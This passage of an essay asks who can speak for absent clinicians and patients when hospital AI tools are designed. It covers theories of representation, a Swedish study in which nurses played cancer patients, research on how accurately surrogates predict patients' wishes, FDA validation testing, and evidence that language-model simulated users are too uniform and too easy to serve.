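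A practical test is whether the group could write down its instruction beforehand and check afterwards that its representative followed it. "The text must be readable in a dark room" passes, but "The alert must suit the night staff" fails because the representative would have to decide what suits them. Whether a need passes can also change. If the team proposes dimming the AI's warnings along with the text, the question is no longer only about legibility, so someone should ask the radiologists.

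Sometimes an outsider may be the better choice even when the group could send a member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five circumstances in which Salkin finds compelling, though not decisive, reasons to allow it. They translate easily to a hospital:

- Members can't get in, perhaps because a vendor only meets senior managers.
- Taking part would be too great a burden, as it might be for a nurse who has just worked a run of nights.
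- The audience would take an outsider more seriously.
- The group asks for an outsider.
- Speaking up would expose a member to serious harm, such as retaliation for criticising her manager.

If engineers listen to doctors but not to nurses, a doctor who speaks for the nurses may get them what they need but also reinforce the engineers' prejudice. Alcoff warns about this danger, so a hospital that can get the engineers to listen to nurses should do that instead.

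### One nurse in the room

Being present is not enough to represent anyone. In the early 1970s, New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other American state. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers. They resembled the women who voted for them, but most did not see themselves as acting for women, according to research that Mansbridge cites. Likewise, a nurse who joins a design group because she enjoys technology may give her own opinions for five workshops without consulting her colleagues.

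A nurse who takes part in co-design may not know that others treat her opinions as the nurses' opinion. Salkin argues that audiences can turn people into representatives by treating them as such. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone treats as speaking for all Black people. The philosophers Townsend and Lupin describe people who are treated this way even though neither they nor the group accept them as a spokesperson, and who can't stop it by protesting. If the only nurse at a workshop says of a threshold, "I'd be fine with 20%", the minutes may record that nursing staff approved it.

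Salkin would put much of the responsibility on the audience. Before treating someone as speaking for a group, the audience should have good reason to think that she knows enough, that she is willing, and that the group has authorised her or would do so. It should also check for any particular reason not to. Salkin admits that this test is demanding, but a design team could still begin by asking the nurse whether she is speaking for herself.

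Phillips emphasizes presence, but she agrees that representatives can't just express themselves. In a 2023 conversation with Asenbaum, she insists that representation is always "representation of others", which may mean holding back one's own concerns.

One nurse is in theory enough to raise a point, but Mansbridge gives practical reasons for sending several. Members of a group think of more points when they can talk to each other, they are more willing to voice an unpopular view if they aren't alone, and there are enough of them to attend the smaller meetings where many decisions are made. Most importantly, they disagree with each other. A night nurse on a surgical ward and a day nurse in intensive care may want opposite things from the same alert, and a team that hears only one of them may think it knows what nurses want.

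Adding more nurses would not make the group representative of patients. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) distinguish the people who operate an AI system from those its decisions affect. A doctor wants an explanation that helps with a decision, while a patient may want one that helps her understand or contest it. Nurses know a lot about patients and often speak up for them, but they should have to meet the same conditions as any other outsider who does so.

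### What an absent group could demand

Salkin thinks that unelected representatives should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. Together with Pitkin's and Mansbridge's arguments, this suggests some conditions that ward nurses could set for anyone who attends in their place, whether a colleague or an outsider:

- We agreed to your speaking for us, and we can replace you.
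- You have talked to us recently about this system, including those of us who work nights, and you tell the team what you don't know.
- You tell us who pays you and what they stand to gain.
- You report our disagreements instead of averaging them into one opinion.
- You keep what we said we want separate from what you think would be good for us. You may argue for either, but you must say which it is.
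- When something comes up that we have never discussed, you bring it back to us before anyone decides.
- Afterwards, you tell us what the team decided and why, especially where you went against our wishes.
- Nobody uses your attendance as proof that we took part.

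## How do user advocates work, and how well do they stand in for users?

Hospitals and software companies rely on various people to speak for absent users. Most have this role through their job and were not chosen by users, so few would meet the conditions that ward nurses might set for a representative. They can be good at pointing out problems users will have, but are less reliable at judging what users would choose. American regulators rarely accept a manufacturer's own staff as participants in the final test of whether people can use a device safely.

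| Stand-in | What they usually know | What they may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical champion (a clinician who promotes a tool to colleagues) | How the ward works and whom to persuade | Why colleagues dislike a tool that the champion likes |
| Clinician-informatician (a clinician who specialises in health software) | What staff need and what the records system can do | What a tool is like over a full shift, if she no longer works on a ward |
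| Usability specialist | How people misread screens, and how to test for it | Which misreading would harm a patient |
| Union or professional representative | Members' worries about workload, blame and monitoring | How one particular ward works |
| Patient advocate | What many patients and families have gone through | What patients who never contact an advocate would want |
| Proxy user (someone who plays the absent user) | Whatever experience of users they bring to the role | Things that only a real user would have experienced |

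Champions are in an awkward position because their role is to win colleagues over, not to report that those colleagues hate the tool. Union representatives are the advocates users are most likely to have elected. They can also bargain over matters that usability specialists have no power to raise, such as whether managers may see how fast each nurse answers a page.

The difference between an advocate and a proxy user matters when neither knows the answer to a question. If an engineer asks whether nurses would mind a second page after ignoring the first, an advocate can admit she doesn't know and go and ask them. A proxy user in the middle of a role-play has to say something, and her guess may sound as confident as an answer based on years of experience. But role-playing can also remind her of details she would leave out of a general description.

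### Stand-ins and go-betweens

In the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues studied, teams used people in place of users in two main ways. (Some also trained models to express users' preferences.)

Some teams recruited people who knew the users or resembled them. In an education project, teachers played children to help researchers design how a robot should interact with them. Another team used actors trained to play patients to explore what caregivers might need from a health counselling bot. One interviewee, who worked on financial services, relied on policymakers to "somehow summarize whatever the affected users are saying". Another turned to colleagues from the same background as the intended users, and admitted that people who work at technology companies are "strange in different ways", but thought they could still point out things that are obvious to anyone who grew up as they did.

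Delgado and colleagues call the main risk of this approach mistaken identity. A team may assume that one teacher can speak for other teachers, or for students because she sees them every day. A software vendor would make the same mistake if it asked its one employee with a nursing degree what nurses want, since she may have left the ward before it used predictive alerts. The easiest people to recruit are also less likely to come from groups that are usually left out.

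Other teams put specialists in user experience or human–computer interaction between the users and the AI engineers. These mediators decided whom to invite and what the participants would do, and explained the technology to them. Using mediators makes sense, because people can't discuss an alarm threshold until someone has explained what it does. According to some papers, mediators also restrained engineers' enthusiasm for technical solutions. But the engineers could end up with little contact with users, and one researcher said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

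A mediator may amplify some voices and leave out others, perhaps without meaning to, a problem known as biased intermediation. For example, a specialist might interview 12 nurses about the sepsis alert and give the engineers a one-page summary. If two night nurses said they often can't reach the doctor on call, but this didn't fit any of the themes, the summary might omit it, and the engineers wouldn't know to ask about it. Having an engineer sit in on the interviews would take little effort and remove much of this risk.

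Delgado and colleagues show that teams use both approaches. But their account of the risks draws mostly on earlier criticism of participation, and they did not test how often stand-ins misjudged what users wanted.

### Nurses who played patients

A Swedish project shows what proxy users can contribute when they know the absent people well. *Proxy Design* (Islind, Lundin and colleagues, 2023) describes more than three years of work with a cancer rehabilitation clinic at Sahlgrenska University Hospital. The team built an information website, a phone app for recording symptoms, and a platform where nurses could see the data and hold video consultations. The patients were mainly women who had survived cancers of the reproductive organs, bladder or bowel. Many had leakage, pain or other lasting effects of treatment that made it hard to leave home.

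A patient representative attended the first meetings but could not continue, and the team struggled to recruit anyone else. The researchers therefore asked the clinic's three specialist nurses to play patients. The researchers also wanted to save time, since they estimated that covering every type of patient would take about 15 interviews. Fifteen interviews is not many for a project of this length, so the patients' poor health is a better justification for using nurses.

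The process had five steps:

1. The nurses agreed on the diagnosis and symptoms of several invented patients, drawing on people they had treated.
2. One nurse played a patient and another played the nurse in a simulated consultation, while two researchers and a facilitator looked on. The nurses then swapped roles.
3. They did this three times in each of three workshops, which covered bowel, sexual and bladder problems. The nine consultations took nine hours of workshop time in total.
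4. The team turned the results into personas (profiles of typical patients) and user stories (short accounts of what each would need to do).
5. Real patients helped revise these, then tried out the prototypes.

The first step let the nurses decide which patients to speak for, as well as what to say on their behalf. As they prepared for the second workshop, one nurse suggested swapping a patient with cervical cancer for one with cancer of the body of the womb, a more common diagnosis at the clinic. But the nurses also noted that patients with cervical cancer had the most problems.

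The role-play revealed behavior that a list of symptoms would have left out. A nurse playing a patient with several serious problems said little about the sexual ones, and her colleague had to coax the details out of her. Designers need to know that patients hold back, because a patient using an app might skip an intrusive question with nobody there to coax her.

In another scene, a nurse played a patient with bladder leakage. When a colleague offered her a chart for recording how much she drank and urinated, she replied, "Well, maybe. If you think it could help." The team later put the chart in the app. A real patient might have given the same answer, but both speakers already used the chart at work. The scene is therefore only weak evidence that patients wanted the chart, though it is good evidence that nurses found it useful.

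### What the real patients changed

After the role-plays, the researchers held three two-hour workshops, each with three or four patients and at least two nurses. (The paper's abstract mentions six proxy design workshops, which seem to include these three.) Most of the patients had used the app for two weeks by then. They found it hard to record symptoms in minutes, so the team removed that function. Some medicines were hard to enter in grams, which led to another redesign. The patients disagreed at first about whether the daily form should have one question per page or several, but they settled on one.

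More problems came up once patients were using the app as part of their care. In a phone consultation, a patient told her nurse that two categories on a stool chart had almost identical wording. Another explained that they didn't always have the phone with them when they went to the toilet, so they might log three visits at once. This affects how nurses should read the times in the record.

Most of these corrections were about using the app at home. The nurses knew the symptoms well, but they had never had to fill in the form several times a day while feeling ill. Clinicians who speak for their colleagues would probably have a similar gap. For example, an informatician can describe a night shift accurately without knowing what it is like to answer her own alert at four in the morning.

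The patients may also have held back some criticism. At one workshop a nurse told them, "You really don't just have to say that it's good", and everyone laughed. It is awkward to criticise a tool in front of the people who made it, especially if they are also treating you. A session without the nurses might have revealed more.

Islind and colleagues acknowledge that nurses might favour their own needs, or think they know better than patients. They conclude that these biases "were not present" once patients had tested the system extensively, but this is too strong. Patients can easily object to a function that annoys them, but they are less likely to notice the absence of one that no nurse thought of. The team also had no version that began with patients for comparison. The patients who came to the workshops were well enough to travel, unlike many of those the method was meant to spare.

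Islind and colleagues recommend using proxies to start a project and to reduce the burden on frail people, but they insist that teams should not use them to exclude anyone. They admit that role-play can miss rare cases and that the patients had to wait longer to learn about the new tools.

Islind and colleagues list other kinds of proxy used in earlier projects. Teachers stood in for children with severe autism, speech therapists for people who had trouble with language, and carers for people with Alzheimer's disease. In one test, researchers tied a rope to healthy people's wrists and pulled it to imitate the involuntary movements of cerebral palsy. Researchers can also recruit people with a milder form of the intended users' condition.

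Feng, Sears and Law argued in 2005 that people without spinal cord injuries could not stand in for people with them, even in tests of speech software where both groups spoke equally well. One reason was that users judge a new tool against the ones they already have, which outsiders have never used. The same is true on a hospital ward, where a nurse compares a sepsis alert with all the other alarms that interrupt her. An engineer who sees the alert on its own may find it reasonable.

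All of these proxies stood in for patients or disabled people, so it is hard to know how well someone could stand in for a clinician. The nurses in the Swedish project did play themselves in half of the roles.

### How often relatives guess right

Medicine has a large body of research on how well people predict each other's wishes, because doctors often have to ask relatives to decide for a patient who can't. The relative, or surrogate, is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

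Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate chose what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that in most studies, researchers instead ask patients what they would want in hypothetical situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers, and the researchers count the matches.

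Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient would want 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that their accuracy was 79% for questions about the patient's current health and 58% for questions about dementia. It seems harder to predict what people would want in a situation they have never been in, and clinicians are in such a situation when a new kind of AI tool arrives.

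Later research has found broadly similar results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found accuracy ranging from 33% to 100% across studies, with a median of 71%. The two reviews aren't fully independent, since the later one also includes research from the 1990s.

Even 68% may exaggerate how much surrogates know. A stroke study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug. Patients and surrogates gave the same answer 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug and 195 of the surrogates said yes. With answers that lopsided, random matching would produce almost as much agreement. Kappa, the measure that the Italian researchers used to compare clinicians' ratings, corrects for this:

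κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, so kappa is only 0.18. Opinion was more evenly divided on whether to join a particular kind of clinical trial. On that question, surrogates matched patients about half the time, and kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

An advocate can answer easy questions correctly without knowing the users well. If nearly all nurses want to be able to read an alert in a dark room, anyone who says so will be right. To find out how well an advocate knows the nurses, a team would have to test her on questions on which nurses disagree.

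### Whether talking to people helps

Shalowitz and colleagues found that neither talking with the patient beforehand nor being chosen by the patient made surrogates more accurate.

Other results are mixed. Clayton and colleagues list a 1998 study of 300 pairs, led by Sulmasy, in which surrogates had 89% higher odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. In Moorman's studies of 2,750 pairs, no kind of advance planning was associated with fewer errors. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If the same is true of user advocates, a short round of interviews could make them more confident but no more accurate.

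Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Sulmasy's study, surrogates who had experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of predicting correctly (odds ratio 0.41). They may have been thinking of what they had seen or would want themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concluded that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside. Similarly, a doctor who once missed a case of sepsis might argue for a lower alarm threshold than most of her colleagues want.

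It may help to show people what the choice involves. In a 2009 study by Volandes, every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. The study had only 14 pairs, so this is weak evidence, but it fits what happened in Zurich, where clinicians changed their minds about an explanation after seeing one. An advocate who asks nurses about an alert should probably show them a draft.

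Stand-ins also tend to know people's general aims better than the specific choices they would make. *More than one in three proxies do not know their loved one's current code status*, a study from an American intensive care unit, found that 2% of proxies were unsure of the patient's goal of care, but 26% were unsure whether the patient would accept life support to reach it. Similarly, almost any advocate knows that nurses want fewer false alarms, but far fewer could say how many missed cases the nurses would accept in exchange.

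### Guessing for one person or for a group

Doctors' guesses about patients can be very good or very bad, depending partly on what researchers ask them to predict. In *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, doctors judged whether each of their own patients wanted to know the risk of dying within a year, something they could have asked the patients. They were right in 285 of 518 cases (55%), which is barely better than chance (kappa 0.066).

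But in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, doctors chose between pairs of hypothetical HIV treatments as they thought patients would, and their choices closely matched the ones patients had made in an earlier study.

The HIV doctors were predicting how patients in general would choose, whereas the cancer doctors were predicting what individual patients wanted. Predicting for a group is easier and closer to what a design team needs. Suppose 70 of a hospital's 100 nurses want the sepsis alert to page the doctor and nurse together, and the other 30 want it to page only the nurse. An advocate who says "page both" is right about the majority despite being wrong about 30 nurses. A surrogate's 68% accuracy therefore doesn't mean that an advocate would get a third of design decisions wrong. But an advocate who knows the majority view can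 still do harm if the 30 nurses all work nights, when the doctor is asleep.

Consulting more stand-ins helps only if they make different mistakes. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a systematic review, found that patients generally cared more about benefits than doctors did and would accept a greater risk of side effects. The studies compared the two groups' own preferences, not doctors' guesses about patients. If doctors answered for patients by asking themselves what they would want, they would tend to err in the same direction, so consulting 20 doctors instead of one would not correct the error.

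The biggest difference between surrogates and advocates is that advocates can usually check their guesses with the people they represent. An advocate for ward nurses can phone the ward, whereas a relative can't ask someone in a coma. The studies of surrogates are therefore a good reason to be wary of advocates who guess, but a less useful guide to those who keep consulting the people they represent. These studies also mostly cover life-and-death decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether someone could predict which of two screens a nurse would misread.

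### When clinicians speak for children

Small children in an emergency depend completely on others to speak for them. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that record voice and video while staff treat a critically ill child. Staff can use the recordings to document and review what they did, and developers can use them to train AI. The paper argues from existing research and does not measure how well clinicians represent children, but it gives good reasons not to leave that task to clinicians alone.

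Clinicians are in the recordings too. De Masi and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording clinical encounters, often because they feared litigation. A doctor who argues for deleting the footage may be protecting the child's privacy, her own career or both, and a design team would find it hard to tell which.

Parents also have their own interests. Some find live video of their child's care reassuring, but it can also cause anxiety or bring back the trauma. They may want a recording to understand what happened, while the staff would prefer that nobody outside the team see it. De Masi and colleagues propose that clinicians control the footage by default, so managers can't use it to monitor them, but that families also have a way to see it.

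A child's interests may differ from everyone else's. De Masi and colleagues imagine a child who is resuscitated at age three and discovers at 18 that commercial AI systems were trained on footage of the resuscitation. They want the bodies that govern such recordings to include parent representatives, experts in paediatric ethics and, where appropriate, youth advocates.

None of these people can know what this child will think in 15 years. A teenage advocate is closer to childhood than a surgeon is, but most teenagers have never been resuscitated. Still, stand-ins with different interests can challenge each other, which makes passing off a personal preference as the child's harder.

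A team can also avoid making decisions that the child might want to make later. De Masi and colleagues suggest that the hospital contact the family within 48 hours and ask separately about each use of the recording, such as staff training or AI development. Until the family agrees, the most restrictive setting would apply. Parents would still speak for the child, but they would not have to decide during an emergency. Restricting use from the start also matters because an objection at 18 is of little use if a company trained its model on the footage years earlier.

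### Staff can help to design, but users have to test

The FDA's guidance on human factors, which covers how people's abilities and limits affect their use of a device, treats stand-ins for users differently at different stages. Manufacturers run formative evaluations during development to find problems. At the end, they run a validation test to show that the intended users can use the device without serious errors.

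| | Formative evaluation | Validation test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Still open to change | Final |
| Participants | Employees may take part, though their results can mislead | Representative users, and employees only in rare cases where every user works for the manufacturer |
| Number | Depends on what the team needs to learn | In general, at least 15 from each distinct group of users |
| Thinking aloud | Allowed | Not acceptable, because it doesn't reflect real use |

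These details come from the 2016 version of the FDA's guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, which the agency reissued in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency still expects validation testing with representative users from each distinct group. Research Collective, another consultancy, lists changes to definitions, documentation and a sample report outline, but none to who takes part.

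The guidance makes recommendations, and not every manufacturer has to send the FDA a validation test. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that it had not always been clear which devices needed one. In May 2026 the FDA published a separate risk-based framework for deciding what information a manufacturer should submit.

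An international standard, IEC 62366-1, also defines a usability engineering process for medical devices. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, lists it among the standards the FDA recognises. Research Collective reports that the FDA's new definition of formative evaluation is closer to the standard's, and describes such evaluation as a way to explore an interface's strengths, weaknesses and unanticipated use errors. The minimum of 15 participants is the FDA's own recommendation.

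If the FDA regulated the sepsis alert as a device, ward nurses and on-call doctors would probably count as distinct groups because they do different things when it goes off. The manufacturer would then need at least 30 people. They should normally live in the United States, since clinical practice and units of measurement vary between countries.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a proportion p of nurses would misread the alert, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen nurses does so is

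1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

This probability is about 79% for a mistake that one nurse in ten would make, but only 14% for one that one in a hundred would make. The calculation also shows why stand-ins can't replace nurses in the test. If the alert contains an abbreviation that every engineer at the company knows, p is zero for the engineers even if many nurses would misread it, so testing 500 engineers would not reveal the problem.

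Stand-ins are better at finding problems with a design than at showing that users won't have any. If an engineer can't work out how to close an alert, nurses may well have the same problem, but an engineer who closes it easily has shown very little about whether nurses could. So a company can reasonably use its own staff to look for faults in an early draft, but not to declare the final version safe.

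Much the same applies to usability specialists and senior clinicians who review a design. The FDA says that an expert review's success depends partly on how well the expert can predict how people will actually use the device, and that several experts will probably find more problems than one. But it also says that some problems can be found only by watching users. In the German heart failure study, two expert reviewers had missed the impossible sodium level.

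The FDA wants manufacturers to observe users as well as interview them, because a participant may make several errors without noticing and have no complaints afterwards.

A company could still leave real nurses out until the validation test, when changes cost the most. Even if all fifteen nurses in the test responded correctly to the alert, the test would show only that nurses can use it safely, not whether they think the ward should have it.

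## Can an AI model stand in for clinicians?

An AI model can point out some faults in a draft before any clinician sees it, but it is a poor guide to what clinicians want or how much they disagree. In most tests, simulated people have been more alike than real ones and easier to deal with. Few of those tests involved clinicians, and no published study seems to have compared simulated and real clinicians helping to design the same medical tool.

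### One meeting, two artificial stand-ins

A preference model is a statistical model trained on choices that particular people made, and its predictions are then counted as their votes. A simulated user is usually a general-purpose language model told to answer as, say, an intensive-care nurse with ten years' experience. Of the two, only the preference model needs real nurses at the start.

To build a preference model for the sepsis alert, a team might show each nurse 50 pairs of possible designs and ask which she would rather work with. A simple version gives each design a score, u, and estimates the chance that she picks design A over design B as

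P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Suppose a model fitted to one nurse's choices scores each alarm design as u = −0.2 × (false pages per night) − 1.0 × (cases caught late per month). Design A goes off at a risk of 20%, causes ten false pages a night and catches one case late each month, so it scores −3. Design B goes off at 40%, causes four false pages and catches three cases late, so it scores −3.8. The model predicts a 69% chance that she would choose A. It can repeat this for any threshold and every nurse in the sample, then add up the predicted votes.

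The preference model's votes would stay the same if an engineer also proposed timing the nurses' responses, because the model has no term for being monitored. A nurse simulated by a current language model would do better, since nurses have often written about that worry and the simulation would probably include it. But its answers couldn't account for pagers not working in this ward's drug room, or for managers using similar figures against a colleague last year, unless somebody put those facts in the prompt. Anyone who knew enough to do that would probably have talked to the nurses already.

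### Preferences that move

Some of the teams that Delgado and colleagues studied used preference models because their systems had to make more decisions than people had time for. One researcher, whose system allocated resources, said people couldn't vote 100 times a day with only a minute or so for each decision.

The same project had trouble earlier, while collecting preferences, because many participants finished with very different priorities from the ones they started with. The researcher compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target". A participant might begin by caring only about access to nearby resources, then, after comparing some pairs of options, wonder whether poverty and income should count too, since other people might care about those.

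Delgado and colleagues warn that preference models become outdated as people change their minds. Retraining can deal with gradual change, so a hospital could ask its nurses again after a month of alerts. Retraining helps less when the questions change people's minds, because the training data then mixes their earlier and later views, and the fitted weights may not describe either.

Language models can go out of date too. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, call this "value lock-in". They note that a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March of that year. A team can give a model recent documents, but the team first has to notice that opinions have changed.

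### If the simulation were perfect

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Fourteen promised greater speed, eight lower costs and eight more diverse data, while six mentioned protecting people from harm. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously but object that language models invent things, reflect minority opinions badly and can't supply measurements such as reaction times. They concede that better models may overcome all of these practical problems. They also argue that substitution conflicts with the values behind participation, which no improvement in accuracy would fix.

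Even if a model correctly predicted every answer that every nurse on the ward would give, the objection about inclusion, which for Agnew and colleagues means sharing power, would be just as strong. A nurse in a workshop can refuse to answer, walk out, or report something unethical to a regulator. She loses those powers if a model takes her place. She also never authorised the model to represent her and can't replace it.

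Agnew and colleagues' objection about representation depends more on how accurate the model is. They agree with Pitkin that a representative must respond to the people represented, and they object that proposals to replace participants with models include no way to correct a model that gets people wrong. But a hospital could show nurses the model's answers and let them overrule it. Agnew and colleagues themselves suggest that participants could supervise the models that stand in for them.

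The last value is understanding. A researcher interprets a participant's answer partly by imagining being in the same position. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a usability laboratory and nudges the mouse, registering a two on a seven-point scale that compares two websites. The researcher can't count this as a preference because they have no idea what the movement meant. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human writing, but its ratings raise a similar doubt. This doubt matters more to a team that needs to know why nurses press a button than to one that only needs to reliably predict which button they will press.

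How much power clinicians lose depends on what the simulation replaces. They lose a great deal if it replaces the meeting that sets the alarm threshold, but very little if it replaces a half-hour check of whether nurses can read a chart, because that check gave them little power to begin with.

### Simulated patients and real ones

A simulation can miss the problem a test is supposed to find. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. Most participants had help from one of three chatbots. The researchers then ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

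Real people using a chatbot chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% for simulated patients. They named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for simulated patients. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. When simulated patients scored 30 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated scores didn't predict the real ones at all.

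In 16 of 30 conversations with real users that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. A developer who had tested the chatbots only on simulated patients would have thought them much more helpful than they were.

Those chatbots dated from 2024. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Ninety-nine people recruited online imagined that they were patients and answered questions about hospital discharge summaries. The models answered the same questions in the role of people with given characteristics, such as age, sex and education. For each group, the researchers measured how many steps on the answer scale separated the models' most common answer from the people's. They also split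 each human group in half at random and compared the halves, to see how much answers differed between people in the same group.

| Questions and group | Average distance, four models | Average distance, two halves of the human group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, no college degree | 0.66–0.91 | 0.44 |
| Facts, college degree | 0.59–0.88 | 0.36 |
| How clear or difficult the summary was, no college degree | 1.13–1.63 | 0.38 |
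| How clear or difficult the summary was, college degree | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65 |

The models also chose "I don't know" less often than people did. For one long, difficult summary, 23% of people's answers about clarity and difficulty were among the less positive options, which the two models retested on it never chose. A hospital checking its leaflets would particularly want to hear from the people who gave the less positive answers.

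Ma and colleagues also report the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers across the whole spread of both, and the models score better on this second measure. For factual questions and people without a degree, Opus 4.6 scored better than the second half of the human group. But a model that always gave the median human answer would get the best score, so the measure rewards the lack of variety that makes simulations misleading.

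### Simulated clinicians

There is less evidence on simulated clinicians. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) created 800 simulated professionals, including oncology pharmacists and clinical investigators, to review an AI assistant that screens patients for a cancer trial. The assistant had approved a patient despite an unconfirmed test result and a drug the trial's rules excluded. The study used recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash).

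When GPT was given personas, the simulated reviewer's profession almost perfectly predicted which evidence it would put first. The association (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.93 with the personas and 0.06 without them. But the researchers had written each profession's responsibilities and review criteria into its description, so the result may largely reflect those descriptions rather than real differences between pharmacists and investigators. No real professionals reviewed the same case for comparison.

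Some studies compare models with real doctors, though on questions of medical judgement rather than design. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, models gave the same first choice as an expert panel on 54% to 64% of questions about early breast cancer. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* describes using models in place of pathologists in a Delphi study, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds to look for consensus. Every model produced more agreement than the real panel had, which the paper presents as a sign that the method works. The same result would be a reason for a design team to worry, because the team needs to know if pathologists disagree about a tool.

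Models can also be too decisive. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians and a language model interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The clinicians left about half of the assessment items unclear or unaddressed. The model left substantially fewer that way and was more likely to commit to an answer. In a design session, a nurse who says "it depends who's on tonight" may be more useful than a model that gives a firm answer.

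*The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that giving models medical roles improved their average performance on emergency cases but worsened it on primary care, so telling a model to be a clinician does not simply add a clinician's point of view.

### Too alike and too well behaved

If 70 of 100 nurses prefer one design, a good simulation should choose it in about 70 of 100 runs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why this often fails. A model may describe the split correctly, yet give the same answer nearly every time when asked to answer as one person. Across 100 survey questions, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 runs. A team could ask the model for the split instead, but would still need real nurses to check the estimate.

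Using a wider range of personas may replace the missing variety with stereotypes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' answers with people's answers to an American survey and one covering 63 countries. They also tested simple statistical methods, such as looking up the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No model beat the best of these methods at predicting individuals' answers, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

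The models reproduced the overall spread of opinion reasonably well but exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to decide which group a team should target, they chose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In a hospital, the same distortion could make doctors and nurses seem more divided than they are and hide disagreements among nurses.

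Simulated people may also be too trusting. On two survey items in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), they expressed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust of the health care system than real people did.

Simulated users are easier to serve than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the service more generously. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that a model navigated phone apps well but did not behave like the people it was meant to imitate. People had trouble remembering earlier screens, while the model could have access to the full history. A nurse has no such record when three colleagues interrupt her before she can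 answer an alert.

Usability teams sometimes test a screen by asking people where they would click first. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve real studies of this kind and found misleading clicks and misleading reasons for them. Changing the persona made only a superficial difference.

Results are more mixed for explanations, the part of a system that developers most often show to clinicians. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, found that models could reproduce most conclusions of one study comparing two kinds of explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended the approach to 14 models and five studies, and found that agreement with people varied by model and task. A team with a new kind of explanation therefore can't tell in advance whether to trust a model's ranking of it against others.

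### Do stronger models help?

Using stronger models has not clearly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the more capable models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, stereotyped at least as much as a small Llama model. In the discharge summary study, Opus 4.6 matched people more closely than Sonnet 4.5 did on factual questions in all seven groups compared, but less closely on clarity and difficulty in five of the seven. The comparison on clarity and difficulty used only eight questions.

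Progress in simulating clinicians may be uneven because developers train models to make fewer mistakes, but a good simulated nurse has to make mistakes as often as real nurses do. If one nurse in five would misread an alert, a model that never misreads it is a worse stand-in than a weaker model that sometimes does.

Still, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are newer than any model in these two studies and might do better. Chen and colleagues also limit their conclusions to models prompted with demographic details, and other methods use much richer information. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who based simulated people on two-hour interviews with a thousand real people. Simulations built this way may well be more faithful, but a hospital would have to interview its nurses to build them.

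### Finding faults early

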